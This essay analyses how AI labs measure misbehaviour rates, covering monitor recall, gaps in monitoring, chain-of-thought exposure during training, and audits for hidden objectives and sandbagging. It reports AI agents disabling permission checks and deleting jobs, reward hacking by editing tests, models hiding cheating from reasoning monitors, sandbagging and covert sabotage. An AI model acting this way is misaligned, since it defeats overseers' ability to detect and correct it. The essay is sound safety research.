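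Checking each flag avoids this problem. If reviewers discard every false alarm, $f$ is effectively zero and the formula reduces to $p = q/r$, where $q$ is now the rate of confirmed cases. Suppose a lab monitors a million episodes, confirms 100 cases and reports a rate of 0.01%. If it catches 90% of real cases, there were about 111 and the true rate is 0.011%. If it catches only 10%, the same published rate corresponds to 1,000 real cases and a true rate of 0.1%.

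Recall in this formula means the recall of the whole process, from the first flag to the reviewer's decision. If the first stage catches 90% of real cases, the second passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases that reach them, overall recall is about 65%. Anthropic tested the second stage of its internal-use pipeline by planting five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. That is a recall of 80%, but with five transcripts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The company also updates the second stage's filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

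Recall also varies with the behaviour. In Anthropic's April tests, the monitor that reads only completions flagged 96% of one set of deliberately stealthy transcripts but 72% of a set of invented chains of thought about high-stakes misbehaviour. The other monitor caught almost none of the attacks using the METR tester's best strategy. A single recall figure is an average over behaviours the lab chose.

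False alarms, by contrast, could make the published rate higher than the true one. If models counted the cases and people confirmed few of them, some of Anthropic's 0.01% may be harmless completions.

### Episodes that nobody monitored

The formula covers only monitored episodes. Suppose the invented lab's monitor failed to run on 0.1% of its episodes, or 1,000 in a million. That is ten times the number of confirmed cases. It's very unlikely that all 1,000 were bad, but the published rate can't rule that out. If one in ten were bad, the unmonitored episodes would contain as many cases as the lab reported.

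How much a gap in monitoring matters depends on why it exists. If a lab picks 5% of its episodes at random, the other 95% are probably similar, and a large enough sample gives a good estimate of the overall rate. If the monitor skips episodes because they are too long, use an unusual tool or crash the logging system, the missing episodes may differ from the rest. However, random sampling rarely catches a one-off event. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a single dangerous action has a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at that rate.

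The August report has a clear example of a systematic gap. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, the agent launched helpers with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A rate per monitored completion would leave the incident out of the numerator and the completions involved out of the denominator.

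A log with no flags is not evidence that there was no misuse if the monitoring was off. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The setting that switched them off also stopped the logging of flags, as rud.is notes, so there were no flags to count in about 133 million exchanges. The evidence about misuse comes from a later review, in which Anthropic ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

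A count can also change when a lab widens its search. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its July review of about 141,000 evaluation transcripts found three cases of models getting into real outside systems. The AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

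The first search gives about two incidents per 100,000 transcripts, and the second gives fewer than one per 100 million. The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show that the models became two thousand times safer between July and September. The first search counted only evaluations in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The second was deliberately broad, and most of its transcripts probably offered no such opportunity. A lab can lower its rate by adding harmless episodes to the denominator.

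### When a lab finds nothing

Labs often report finding no cases. In the September card, Anthropic says its internal monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. Finding no cases in $n$ episodes limits how high the rate could be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

If the true rate is $p$ and recall is $r$, each episode has a chance $pr$ of producing a confirmed case. The chance of finding none in $n$ episodes is $(1-pr)^n$, or about $e^{-npr}$ when $pr$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives $npr = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about

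$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{nr}$$

The table applies both formulas to a million monitored episodes.

| Recall | True rate if the lab confirms 100 cases | Upper bound if it confirms none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% |

A million episodes with no confirmed cases gives a low upper bound on the incident rate, even at 1% recall. But nobody knows the recall for behaviour that a model is trying to hide. If the monitor misses every instance of strategic deception, the recall $r$ is zero and no number of clean episodes gives a bound. The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. In RL, a model makes many attempts at the same problem, so a million episodes may contain far fewer than a million separate opportunities to misbehave.

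Labs that report zero cases should also report how many episodes they checked. For example, Anthropic's classifier for credential misuse never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training environments. To support a claim of "below 0.01%" from that result alone, the company would need at least 30,000 episodes if the classifier catches every case, or 60,000 if it catches half. The system card does not say how many episodes were checked.

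### Anthropic's test of its own recall

Anthropic has published one recall figure for its RL monitoring. A key component detected roughly 90% of realistic reward hacks often enough for a severe rating. It also reliably detected several datasets from earlier research that are known to make models trained on them broadly misaligned.

This 90% is the share of hacks that the monitor would have brought to the attention of staff. It can't be used as $r$ in the formula, because $r$ is the share of individual episodes that the monitor flags. Suppose there are ten hacks, each with the same number of episodes, and a hack counts as severe if the monitor flags at least 2% of the episodes that contain it. If the monitor flags 30% of episodes for nine of the hacks and 1% for the tenth, it meets that threshold for 90% of the hacks but flags only about 27% of the episodes. Anthropic has not published the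 threshold, the number of hacks or the detection rate for each.

The measure suits its purpose, because a hack that spreads through training will appear in thousands of episodes, and staff need to notice only some of them to find and fix the flaw. The measure is much less useful for rare behaviour, because a monitor that catches one case in four will often miss something that happens once or twice. Anthropic warns that its RL monitors may not reliably catch the kind of reckless actions seen in early internal use of Mythos Preview if they occurred only rarely in training.

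The test also used hacks that Anthropic already knew about. People usually learn of a hack because a monitor flagged it or someone reading a transcript noticed something odd, so known hacks tend to be easier to detect. The monitor's misses support this. It did not reliably catch a model that did only the part of a task that would be graded, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. It classified an attempt to misuse a tool as merely inefficient. These all resemble ordinary mediocre work, and undiscovered hacks may well look similar. The monitor missed another hack because the training prompt had described it as permissible, a technique called inoculation prompting that is meant to stop a model from generalising a hack into worse behaviour.

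Anthropic has some better evidence about unknown problems. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from RL monitoring, the automated behavioural audit and similar settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and did not see many important cases that the models had missed. Reading random transcripts can reveal a hack that nobody thought to test for, but it provides little evidence about rare behaviour because people can read only a limited number. If they read 1,000 random episodes and found no missed cases, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases would be 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% in the September card.

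Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the report to say that it had tested only one component. It also removed the word "diverse" from its description of the hacks, which it had originally called "a diverse set". It kept the conclusion that the monitoring gives "strong (though not perfect) observability" into reward hacks.

The correction makes the result harder to interpret and doesn't necessarily favour Anthropic. If an episode has to pass through other stages before anyone sees it, the full system catches at most what the component catches, and probably less. If other monitors run alongside the component, the full system may catch more. Anthropic also ran an adversarial test, and the model disguised some hacks well enough to avoid a severe rating.

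### Why rates are hard to compare

The card for Claude Opus 5 also gives a figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which Anthropic calls comparable to the rate for Mythos 5. But the behaviours listed for Opus 5 differ from those for Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5 list includes getting around network restrictions and trying to gain illegitimate access to a service, while the Mythos 5.1 list includes broken permission checks and unrestricted helper agents. Even if the lists matched, two upper bounds couldn't show which model was better behaved.

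The monitoring changed over the same period. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had expanded its offline monitoring to cover most other forms of internal agent use, and the newly covered traffic may have a higher or lower incident rate than the rest. The safeguards and the instructions given to helper agents also changed. In the September card, Anthropic says the new model may distort users' intentions slightly more often when it instructs helper agents, but that these changes could explain the difference.

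An incident rate can depend heavily on which environments it covers and what counts as a case. The credential-misuse classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 in the older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the model's full training mix, which includes newer environments. A reader who saw only the first result would think the problem was negligible. The rate of rewarded cheating was 0.06%, while the rate of attempted cheating was roughly 20% to 28% for every model in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shares with other recent models. These two rates come from somewhat different sets of environments, but most of the gap surely exists because the first rate counts only cheating that succeeded.

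To make comparisons fairer, Anthropic used the same judge model for every model's training episodes and, where it could, compared models on shared environments. On that basis, the new model's rate of 0.06% looks good against the 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models in the same family of coding environments. But the judge's recall, the share of cheating it catches, could differ between models. If the judge caught 80% of an earlier model's cheating and reported 0.12%, and caught 40% of the new model's and reported 0.06%, the true rate would be 0.15% for both. There is no evidence that recall fell so sharply, and cheating on a coding task usually leaves visible traces. But the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected, so it is worth checking whether recall fell.

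Estimates from tests that search for failures have a similar problem. Anthropic warns in a post on its alignment science blog that differences between models may partly reflect how hard the researchers looked, because they adapted their scenarios to the models they were working with.

Comparisons between labs are even less reliable because the labs count different things. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of internal coding sessions, a rate of 0.01% or less, which is similar to Anthropic's. But OpenAI counted alerts of a certain severity per session, including those from its testers' attacks, while Anthropic counted completions that showed particular behaviours. For a useful comparison, both labs would have to agree on what counts as a case and what unit to divide by, run the same monitor on similar tasks, and measure recall separately for each lab's models.

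### The case for publishing imperfect rates

An executive summary that reports a rate of "fewer than 0.01%" will reassure many readers who never learn the denominator. Given this and the other caveats, a lab might reasonably decide to publish no rates, but it can reduce the risk of misleading readers by publishing a few more numbers beside the rate. Disclosure rules could require those numbers.

Even without those numbers, the count of confirmed cases is a minimum. If a lab confirms 100 cases of cheating, there were at least 100, whatever its recall. A lab can also learn a lot from running the same monitor on the same environments over time, provided it checks that recall hasn't changed. The cases behind a rate are often more informative than the rate. rud.is considers the accounts of specific incidents the useful part of the August report and the overall risk labels the least interesting.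 Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would detect a serious problem, but he came to value the reports for such disclosures.

Readers should check how a lab searched for incidents before judging its reported rate. A lab that improves its monitor from 10% to 90% recall will report nine times as many cases even if its models behave exactly as before, and a lab that monitors nothing will report none. Readers who treat a higher rate as proof of a worse model therefore reward labs for looking less carefully.

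Publishing a number also gives outsiders a specific claim to challenge. After Anthropic reported three incidents in July, Rep. Casar's office asked whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. There was a fourth, which Anthropic found while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

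## When graders read the chain of thought by mistake

If a grader can read a model's chain of thought and lowers the score for what it contains, training can teach the model to hide its intentions, even when the lab doesn't use its monitors in scoring. Chain-of-thought exposure means that a grader can read the chain of thought, whether or not this affects the score. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed exposure in several models, nearly always caused by a mistake.

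### What happens when training penalises bad thoughts

The best evidence that exposure can do harm is the March 2025 OpenAI experiment mentioned earlier. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), which reports the experiment in full, also shows how much detection a lab could lose. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, a monitor that read the chain of thought along with the model's actions caught 95% of instances of the two most widespread hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

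The researchers used a less advanced model and coding tasks where it could easily cheat by editing the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They rewarded one version of the model for passing the tests, and a second version only if it also avoided triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought. To measure cheating without relying on the monitor, they counted solutions that passed the tests but failed once the model's edits were undone.

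The first version cheated more and more, but its reasoning showed this so openly that the monitor caught nearly all of it. The second solved more tasks honestly but still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Typically, its reasoning listed some plausible strategies and files to check, and then it edited a test to make it pass.

Early in training, the penalty looked like a pure improvement, with more honest solutions and no more cheating than in the first version. The researchers could see when this changed because they had their own count of the cheating, which labs don't have for most real tasks.

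The exposure in this experiment was stronger than accidental exposure usually is. The penalty applied in every episode and targeted the reasoning directly, while accidental exposure usually affects a small share of episodes and involves graders meant to assess something else. The hacks were also simple enough to carry out with little reasoning, and Baker and colleagues expect complex ones to be harder to hide. The experiment shows that exposure can ruin a monitor, but it doesn't establish whether exposure damaged any particular released model.

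### Training on outputs can have a similar effect

The chain of thought can also change when no grader reads it. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (July 2025), a team from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles. Wong and colleagues used the same small model. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector and give its answer with a short explanation. The team penalised the word "detector" only in the explanation, but in some runs the word disappeared from the chain of thought as well.

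A second set-up was closer to real reward hacking. The model had a computer terminal and a checking program that contained the correct answer. The team altered the puzzles so that nobody could solve them honestly, so the model could succeed only by reading the answer from the program or tampering with the program. When the team penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model kept reading the answer from a variable with that name. It usually wrote "answer" instead. In another version, a judge model penalised any mention of reading the program's code. These mentions became rarer in both the output and the reasoning, though the model's success rate also fell, from 93.8% to 82.6%.

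The team suggested two mechanisms. First, the same model writes both the reasoning and the output, so a habit it learns for the output can carry over to the reasoning. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it. Harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

Commenters on the note reasonably objected that the model had to cheat to earn the full reward, that the cheating needed hardly any thought, and that the penalty was designed to encourage concealment. One commenter expected the effect to be weaker in larger models, which may distinguish more sharply between reasoning and answer. The team replied that the effect had not been hard to find, since the first two phrases they penalised both produced it. In a longer run with the judge, the model's reasoning mentioned the code even less, and its success rate recovered to 87%.

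A follow-up on turntrout, the website of project mentor Alex Turner, reports the same effect in new environments and tests two remedies. One uses separate models for the reasoning and the output. The other, reward targeting, appears to be an idea the team had sketched in the comments on the first note, of letting a penalty on the output adjust only how the model writes the output. Compared with ordinary training, the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with no loss in task performance.

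Ordinary training settings may also affect how informative a chain of thought is. The Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. In the run with a KL penalty, a common setting that keeps a model close to its starting point, the model's reasoning did not match its cheating. The model trained without the penalty reasoned openly about cheating. Two runs are thin evidence, but the result fits a wider pattern. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage into grading as one of several ways labs could lose the ability to monitor reasoning. So even if outsiders could verify that no grader had read a model's chain of thought, they would still have to measure whether it was informative.

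### Anthropic's exposures

The earliest disclosed case involved Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) reported it in a pilot risk report that October, after questions from METR. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reviews this and later cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). In its view, the Opus 4 exposure seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to keep the chain of thought away from graders.

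On 5 December 2025, Anthropic amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Readers could not check this. Two months later, the system card for Opus 4.6 reported a technical error that had exposed the chain of thought in a very small number of episodes, which Redwood puts at less than 0.01%. However, these episodes were concentrated near the end of training, which Redwood considers a particularly influential stage.

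In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed the much larger error behind the 8% figure for Mythos Preview. It affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had also affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the small error, before the large one reached Mythos Preview. It estimates that staff could have noticed the problem in a few hours (reading 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have been enough) and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation, and its time estimates deserve similar caution. But even a check that took ten times as long would have cost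 little compared with training a frontier model.

The error happened again in later models. One comment under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* says it affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7, and another says Opus 4.8 had a much milder case. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz quotes, later gave new estimates of the share of episodes that leaked the chain of thought and that Anthropic then trained on: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

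Two of these are well below the earlier figures, but the drop alone isn't good news. The earlier figures covered all the episodes that the error affected, and a model doesn't necessarily learn from every episode. Under the earlier RL weighting formula, for example, a group of attempts that all earn the same score has no effect on the model. The August estimate is about two thirds of the earlier figure for Mythos Preview but less than a fifth of it for Opus 4.7. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the change in definition and how much from better measurement.

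The August estimates are also lower bounds. Anthropic wrote that it had believed it had removed almost all sources of leakage, "only to discover additional sources" on further analysis. The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is ten times the one for Opus 4.8, so exposure has not declined steadily from model to model.

### Whether exposure changed the Claude models

Showing a grader the chain of thought can change the model being trained only if it affects the score. One commenter on Redwood's post argued that it probably didn't in these cases, because whether a spreadsheet is correct doesn't depend on what the model was thinking, so a grader checking the spreadsheet should ignore the reasoning. Another replied that a grading model might well mark an episode down if it read that the model intended to cheat, even if the grader's instructions mentioned only the task. Anthropic's April update supports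 the second commenter to some extent. Anthropic reported there that the exposed reasoning reached preference models in some cases. Preference models are trained to judge which responses are better, and unlike a simple test of the answer, they can react to anything in the text. Anthropic did not say how many of the exposed episodes these models scored.

The main sign of an effect comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a secret side task without a monitor noticing the second. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. On a similar private test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. In April, Anthropic considered it plausible that the exposure had some effect but did not know whether it was significant.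 According to Mowshowitz, by August the company believed that exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, although it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

According to a comment citing the Opus 4.8 system card, the sharp drop in exposure since Opus 4.7 had no significant effect on success in SHADE-Arena or on a separate set of monitorability tests. However, Opus 4.8 was worse than other recent Claude models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, as one would expect if exposure had been teaching that skill. I don't think either comparison settles much, because the models differ in many other ways. Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, and that alone could have made it better at keeping secrets. The clean test would be to train the same model again without the error, which is very expensive for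 a frontier model.

Damage can also pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If a model became less candid because graders read its reasoning, a successor trained on its transcripts could inherit the habit even after staff had fixed the error.

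Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put considerably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that the accidents matter less than the lack of a clear separation between Claude models' thinking and their answers, which lets ordinary training on answers shape the thinking too, much as in the MATS experiments. If he is right, Anthropic's published exposure rates cover only the smaller part of the problem.

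Anthropic's main defence is that its safety case doesn't depend much on candid reasoning. In the April update, it wrote that it had "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It relied on the weaker claim that a model probably can't do long, step-by-step reasoning about something without writing about it in its reasoning text. Anthropic cited a test in which it replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, which suggests that the exact wording held no hidden information. Redwood accepts that preserving the chain of thought was not a top priority for Anthropic, and says the incidents should not be taken as typical of the company's safety work.

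This defence is reasonable, but it has limits. Anthropic's argument about misalignment in the August report starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they are bad at keeping things out of the chain of thought. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The tests run on finished models, so they should detect any increase in the ability to keep secrets, whatever caused it. They are less useful for detecting thoughts that a model could write down but no longer does, which are the thoughts a grader's disapproval would be most likely to remove.

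### OpenAI's exposure

OpenAI disclosed its own case in May 2026, which Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when training grades the chain of thought, and ran it on previous training runs. OpenAI found that grading models had been able to read the chain of thought in some of the RL for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

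OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, for two reasons. First, graders that could see the chain of thought agreed with graders that could not about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. Second, its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can work from the model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found the score unaffected. The repeated run is better evidence than anything Anthropic has published about its own exposures, because it is a direct comparison on the same model.

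Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It still worried that both tests could miss a small effect. Redwood had no exact figures, so it used illustrative ones. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought would be hard to see.

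Redwood then described how a small effect could matter. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for itself, and the grader gives those episodes a lower score. The model learns to stop mentioning it and otherwise reasons as before. A general monitorability score would barely change, but researchers would have lost the clearest evidence that something was wrong with the model.

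The affected share of all episodes in this example would be

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 15 in a million. The review prints $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the grader reacted in 1% of the affected episodes, the rate Redwood uses in a footnote. There it supposes that the whole run involved ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and arrives at 1.5 billion affected tokens. At 0.1%, the number is 150 million.

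The slip matters somewhat, because Redwood then argues that even this tiny fraction of a frontier run could involve more RL than almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. The correct fraction is ten times smaller, which reduces the argument's margin by the same factor. The argument could still hold, but only OpenAI knows how large the run was. OpenAI omitted the size because the scale of its RL is commercially sensitive, and Redwood calls this the most important fact missing from the post.

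A rule of thumb from another of Redwood's footnotes shows why the scale is so important. Let $\varepsilon$ be the spread in scores caused by the chain of thought, divided by the total spread in scores. Training on $N$ episodes should then change the chain of thought about as much as training on

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \varepsilon N$$

episodes in which the score depends on nothing else. Take $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, an effect much too small to notice by comparing graders. In a run of a million episodes, this amounts to 100 episodes of direct pressure, which is probably harmless. In a run of 100 million it amounts to 10,000, as many as the MATS team used in its runs with the judge. The rule assumes a simple training algorithm that takes small steps, and Redwood suspects that the labs' own RL teams know much more about how this scales. But without $N$, outsiders can't get even a rough answer from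 it.

OpenAI addressed the question of scale in another way, by running several experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. The properties it measured did not change, and in all but one of the experiments, the number of affected samples was larger than for any of the released models. Redwood found this compelling for the properties that OpenAI examined, such as how confident the model sounds in its reasoning, but cautioned that other properties may change much faster. Changing a model's general style of reasoning might take much more training than getting it to drop one rare kind of remark. Redwood suggested that OpenAI repeat the experiments with remarks of that kind. It also asked for the average difference between the scores of sighted and blind graders, divided by the spread of scores in training. This ratio is close to $\varepsilon$.

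Redwood thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that exposure had led these models to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or similarly concerning thoughts. Even if it had, Redwood expected that a model's chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because planning an action usually takes some written reasoning. Monitoring for harmful acts would therefore work about as well as before, but researchers would have less evidence about the model's goals.

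### Three ways to read the missing evidence

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its post and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but some gaps remained. For example, OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the power-seeking scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood described three ways of handling such gaps, and its verdict on the post depends heavily on which one a reader chooses.

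OpenAI's post looks very reasonable if the reader assumes that whatever OpenAI left out supports its conclusion. It looks a bit worse if the reader judges only what OpenAI has shown, because in several places staff say that something is fine without saying how they know. Redwood's own assessment is closest to this second reading. If the reader instead assumes that OpenAI picked its evidence to reassure people, Redwood considers the post "absolutely not convincing".

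I think the second reading is the right default for nearly all claims labs make about training. The third is too harsh about motives, since a lab that wanted to hide the problem could have said nothing. The first depends on the lab being right about its own training as well as honest. Anthropic apparently sincerely believed each time that it had removed almost all of the leakage, and it was wrong. For the same reason, even a trusting reader should treat the 0.27% for Opus 4.8 as a minimum.

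The third reading still helps outsiders decide what to ask for. To convince a reader who assumes the worst, OpenAI would have to disclose the size of the run, the raw comparison between graders, and enough about its detector for someone else to judge what it might miss. Redwood's general point was that outsiders would need more information from OpenAI to rely less on trusting it.

### How the errors came to light

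The technical errors were in the labs' training code, and outsiders discovered none of them. Even well-informed outsiders guessed wrong. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' chains of thought free of this pressure. Its evidence was that OpenAI's models, such as the older o3, seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, and that it had heard of people at OpenAI working hard on the problem. OpenAI's disclosure came soon afterwards. Both points may well have been accurate, and the staff's work may even have led to the detector. But one model's candour is very weak evidence about which graders could read the reasoning of later models.

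Both labs looked for the errors and chose to publish them, and Redwood thanked them for their openness. As with incident rates, a lab that never looks has nothing to report, so a lab's silence about exposure is weak evidence that none occurred unless the lab also describes how it searched.

OpenAI now has a system that should catch such errors, though Redwood says only that it hopes this will prevent a recurrence. Webull, an investment platform, reported that Anthropic's new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes. That would be far below the 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but whether it is low enough depends on how many episodes there are, which graders see the reasoning and when in training this happens. The target is also hard to verify, since Anthropic's past estimates have been lower bounds.

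Redwood warns against focusing too much on this one error. It considers it very plausible that training on outputs, or on transcripts from earlier models, has done more to make reasoning unreliable than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It worries more about how long the mistakes lasted, since each lab trained several models before finding them. It expects such mistakes to become more common as labs hand more development work to AI systems.

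## What tests on the released model can show

Outsiders who test a released model can refute a lab's claims about how it behaves. It is much harder for them to infer how the model was trained, because different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour.

### From behaviour back to training

Suppose a tester observes behaviour $B$ and wants to know which of two training histories, $H_1$ or $H_2$, produced it. Bayes' rule gives

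$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid B)}{P(H_2 \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid H_1)}{P(B \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

A behaviour is evidence for one training history over another only if it is more likely under that history. Credential guessing is weak evidence because every production Claude model that Anthropic tested does it. To isolate the effect of the faulty login tasks, a tester would need a comparable model that never trained on them, and only Anthropic knows whether one exists.

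Even labs with full records have trouble with this inference. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls the content of its chain of thought much better than earlier models, and that this ability grew during RL. Graders that read the chain of thought could have caused it, but OpenAI is fairly confident that they did not, and has more or less ruled out changes to the model's architecture. It was still looking for the cause when it published the system card. An outsider who measured the same ability would have even less reason to blame the graders.

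Tests on a released model can reveal odd behavior without revealing its cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. The text suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Users could have seen the odd replies, but they didn't have the activations that suggested the explanation or the training data that confirmed it.

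### The hidden-objective experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim, a form of reward hacking, and trained it to conceal it. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling the teams what was wrong with it. Three teams found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three could search the training data and examine the model's internals. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the aim.

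The experiment also introduced a way to get a model to write the user's side of a conversation. This can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

Later work repeated the challenge with AI agents as the auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report that a single agent found the aim in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers had developed the agent on this challenge, so it may do worse on others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later showed that agents with their activation-reading tool could succeed without the training data, but the agents still needed the activations, which customers of a closed model don't get.

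*AuditBench* suggests that access to a model's internals may not be what auditors need most. Its 56 test models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, trained in by one of four recipes. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading internals, by having the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format. The next best tools had the model write the user's turn, or supplied the first words of its answer.

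These methods need only a flexible interface, but released products often don't provide one. Anthropic, for example, does not generally let outside users supply the start of an answer for Claude Opus 4.6 or newer models. Safeguards can also send a request to a different model. In one set of adversarial coding tests, testers sent requests to Fable 5.1, but 95% of the valid responses came from Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't know this would have drawn conclusions about the wrong model.

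Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models from the easiest training recipe and 22.2% on models from the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. An outsider would therefore need to know something about the training to judge how much a failed audit means, but the audit was supposed to reveal that information. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

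Auditors can also wrongly flag a harmless model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internals. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three harmless ones.

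When the second team could fine-tune the models, it got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes also improved harmless models. The first team had designed its models to fool the auditors, so accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. Even so, an outsider who announces that a lab has missed sandbagging could easily be wrong.

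Audits work better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. Within two hours, a researcher working with an auditing agent told all three apart from two benign models. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one, because averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured the incriminating ones. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

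Outsiders would have found this harder, because the models did most of their sabotage on tasks like the ones Anthropic's staff do. Anthropic could build realistic versions of these tasks, while an outside tester would have to guess what they look like.

### What access to training checkpoints adds

Some properties of a model are hard to see in its ordinary behaviour. For example, a reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, which may differ from what its developers want. While a grader is watching, it can look identical to a well-aligned model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

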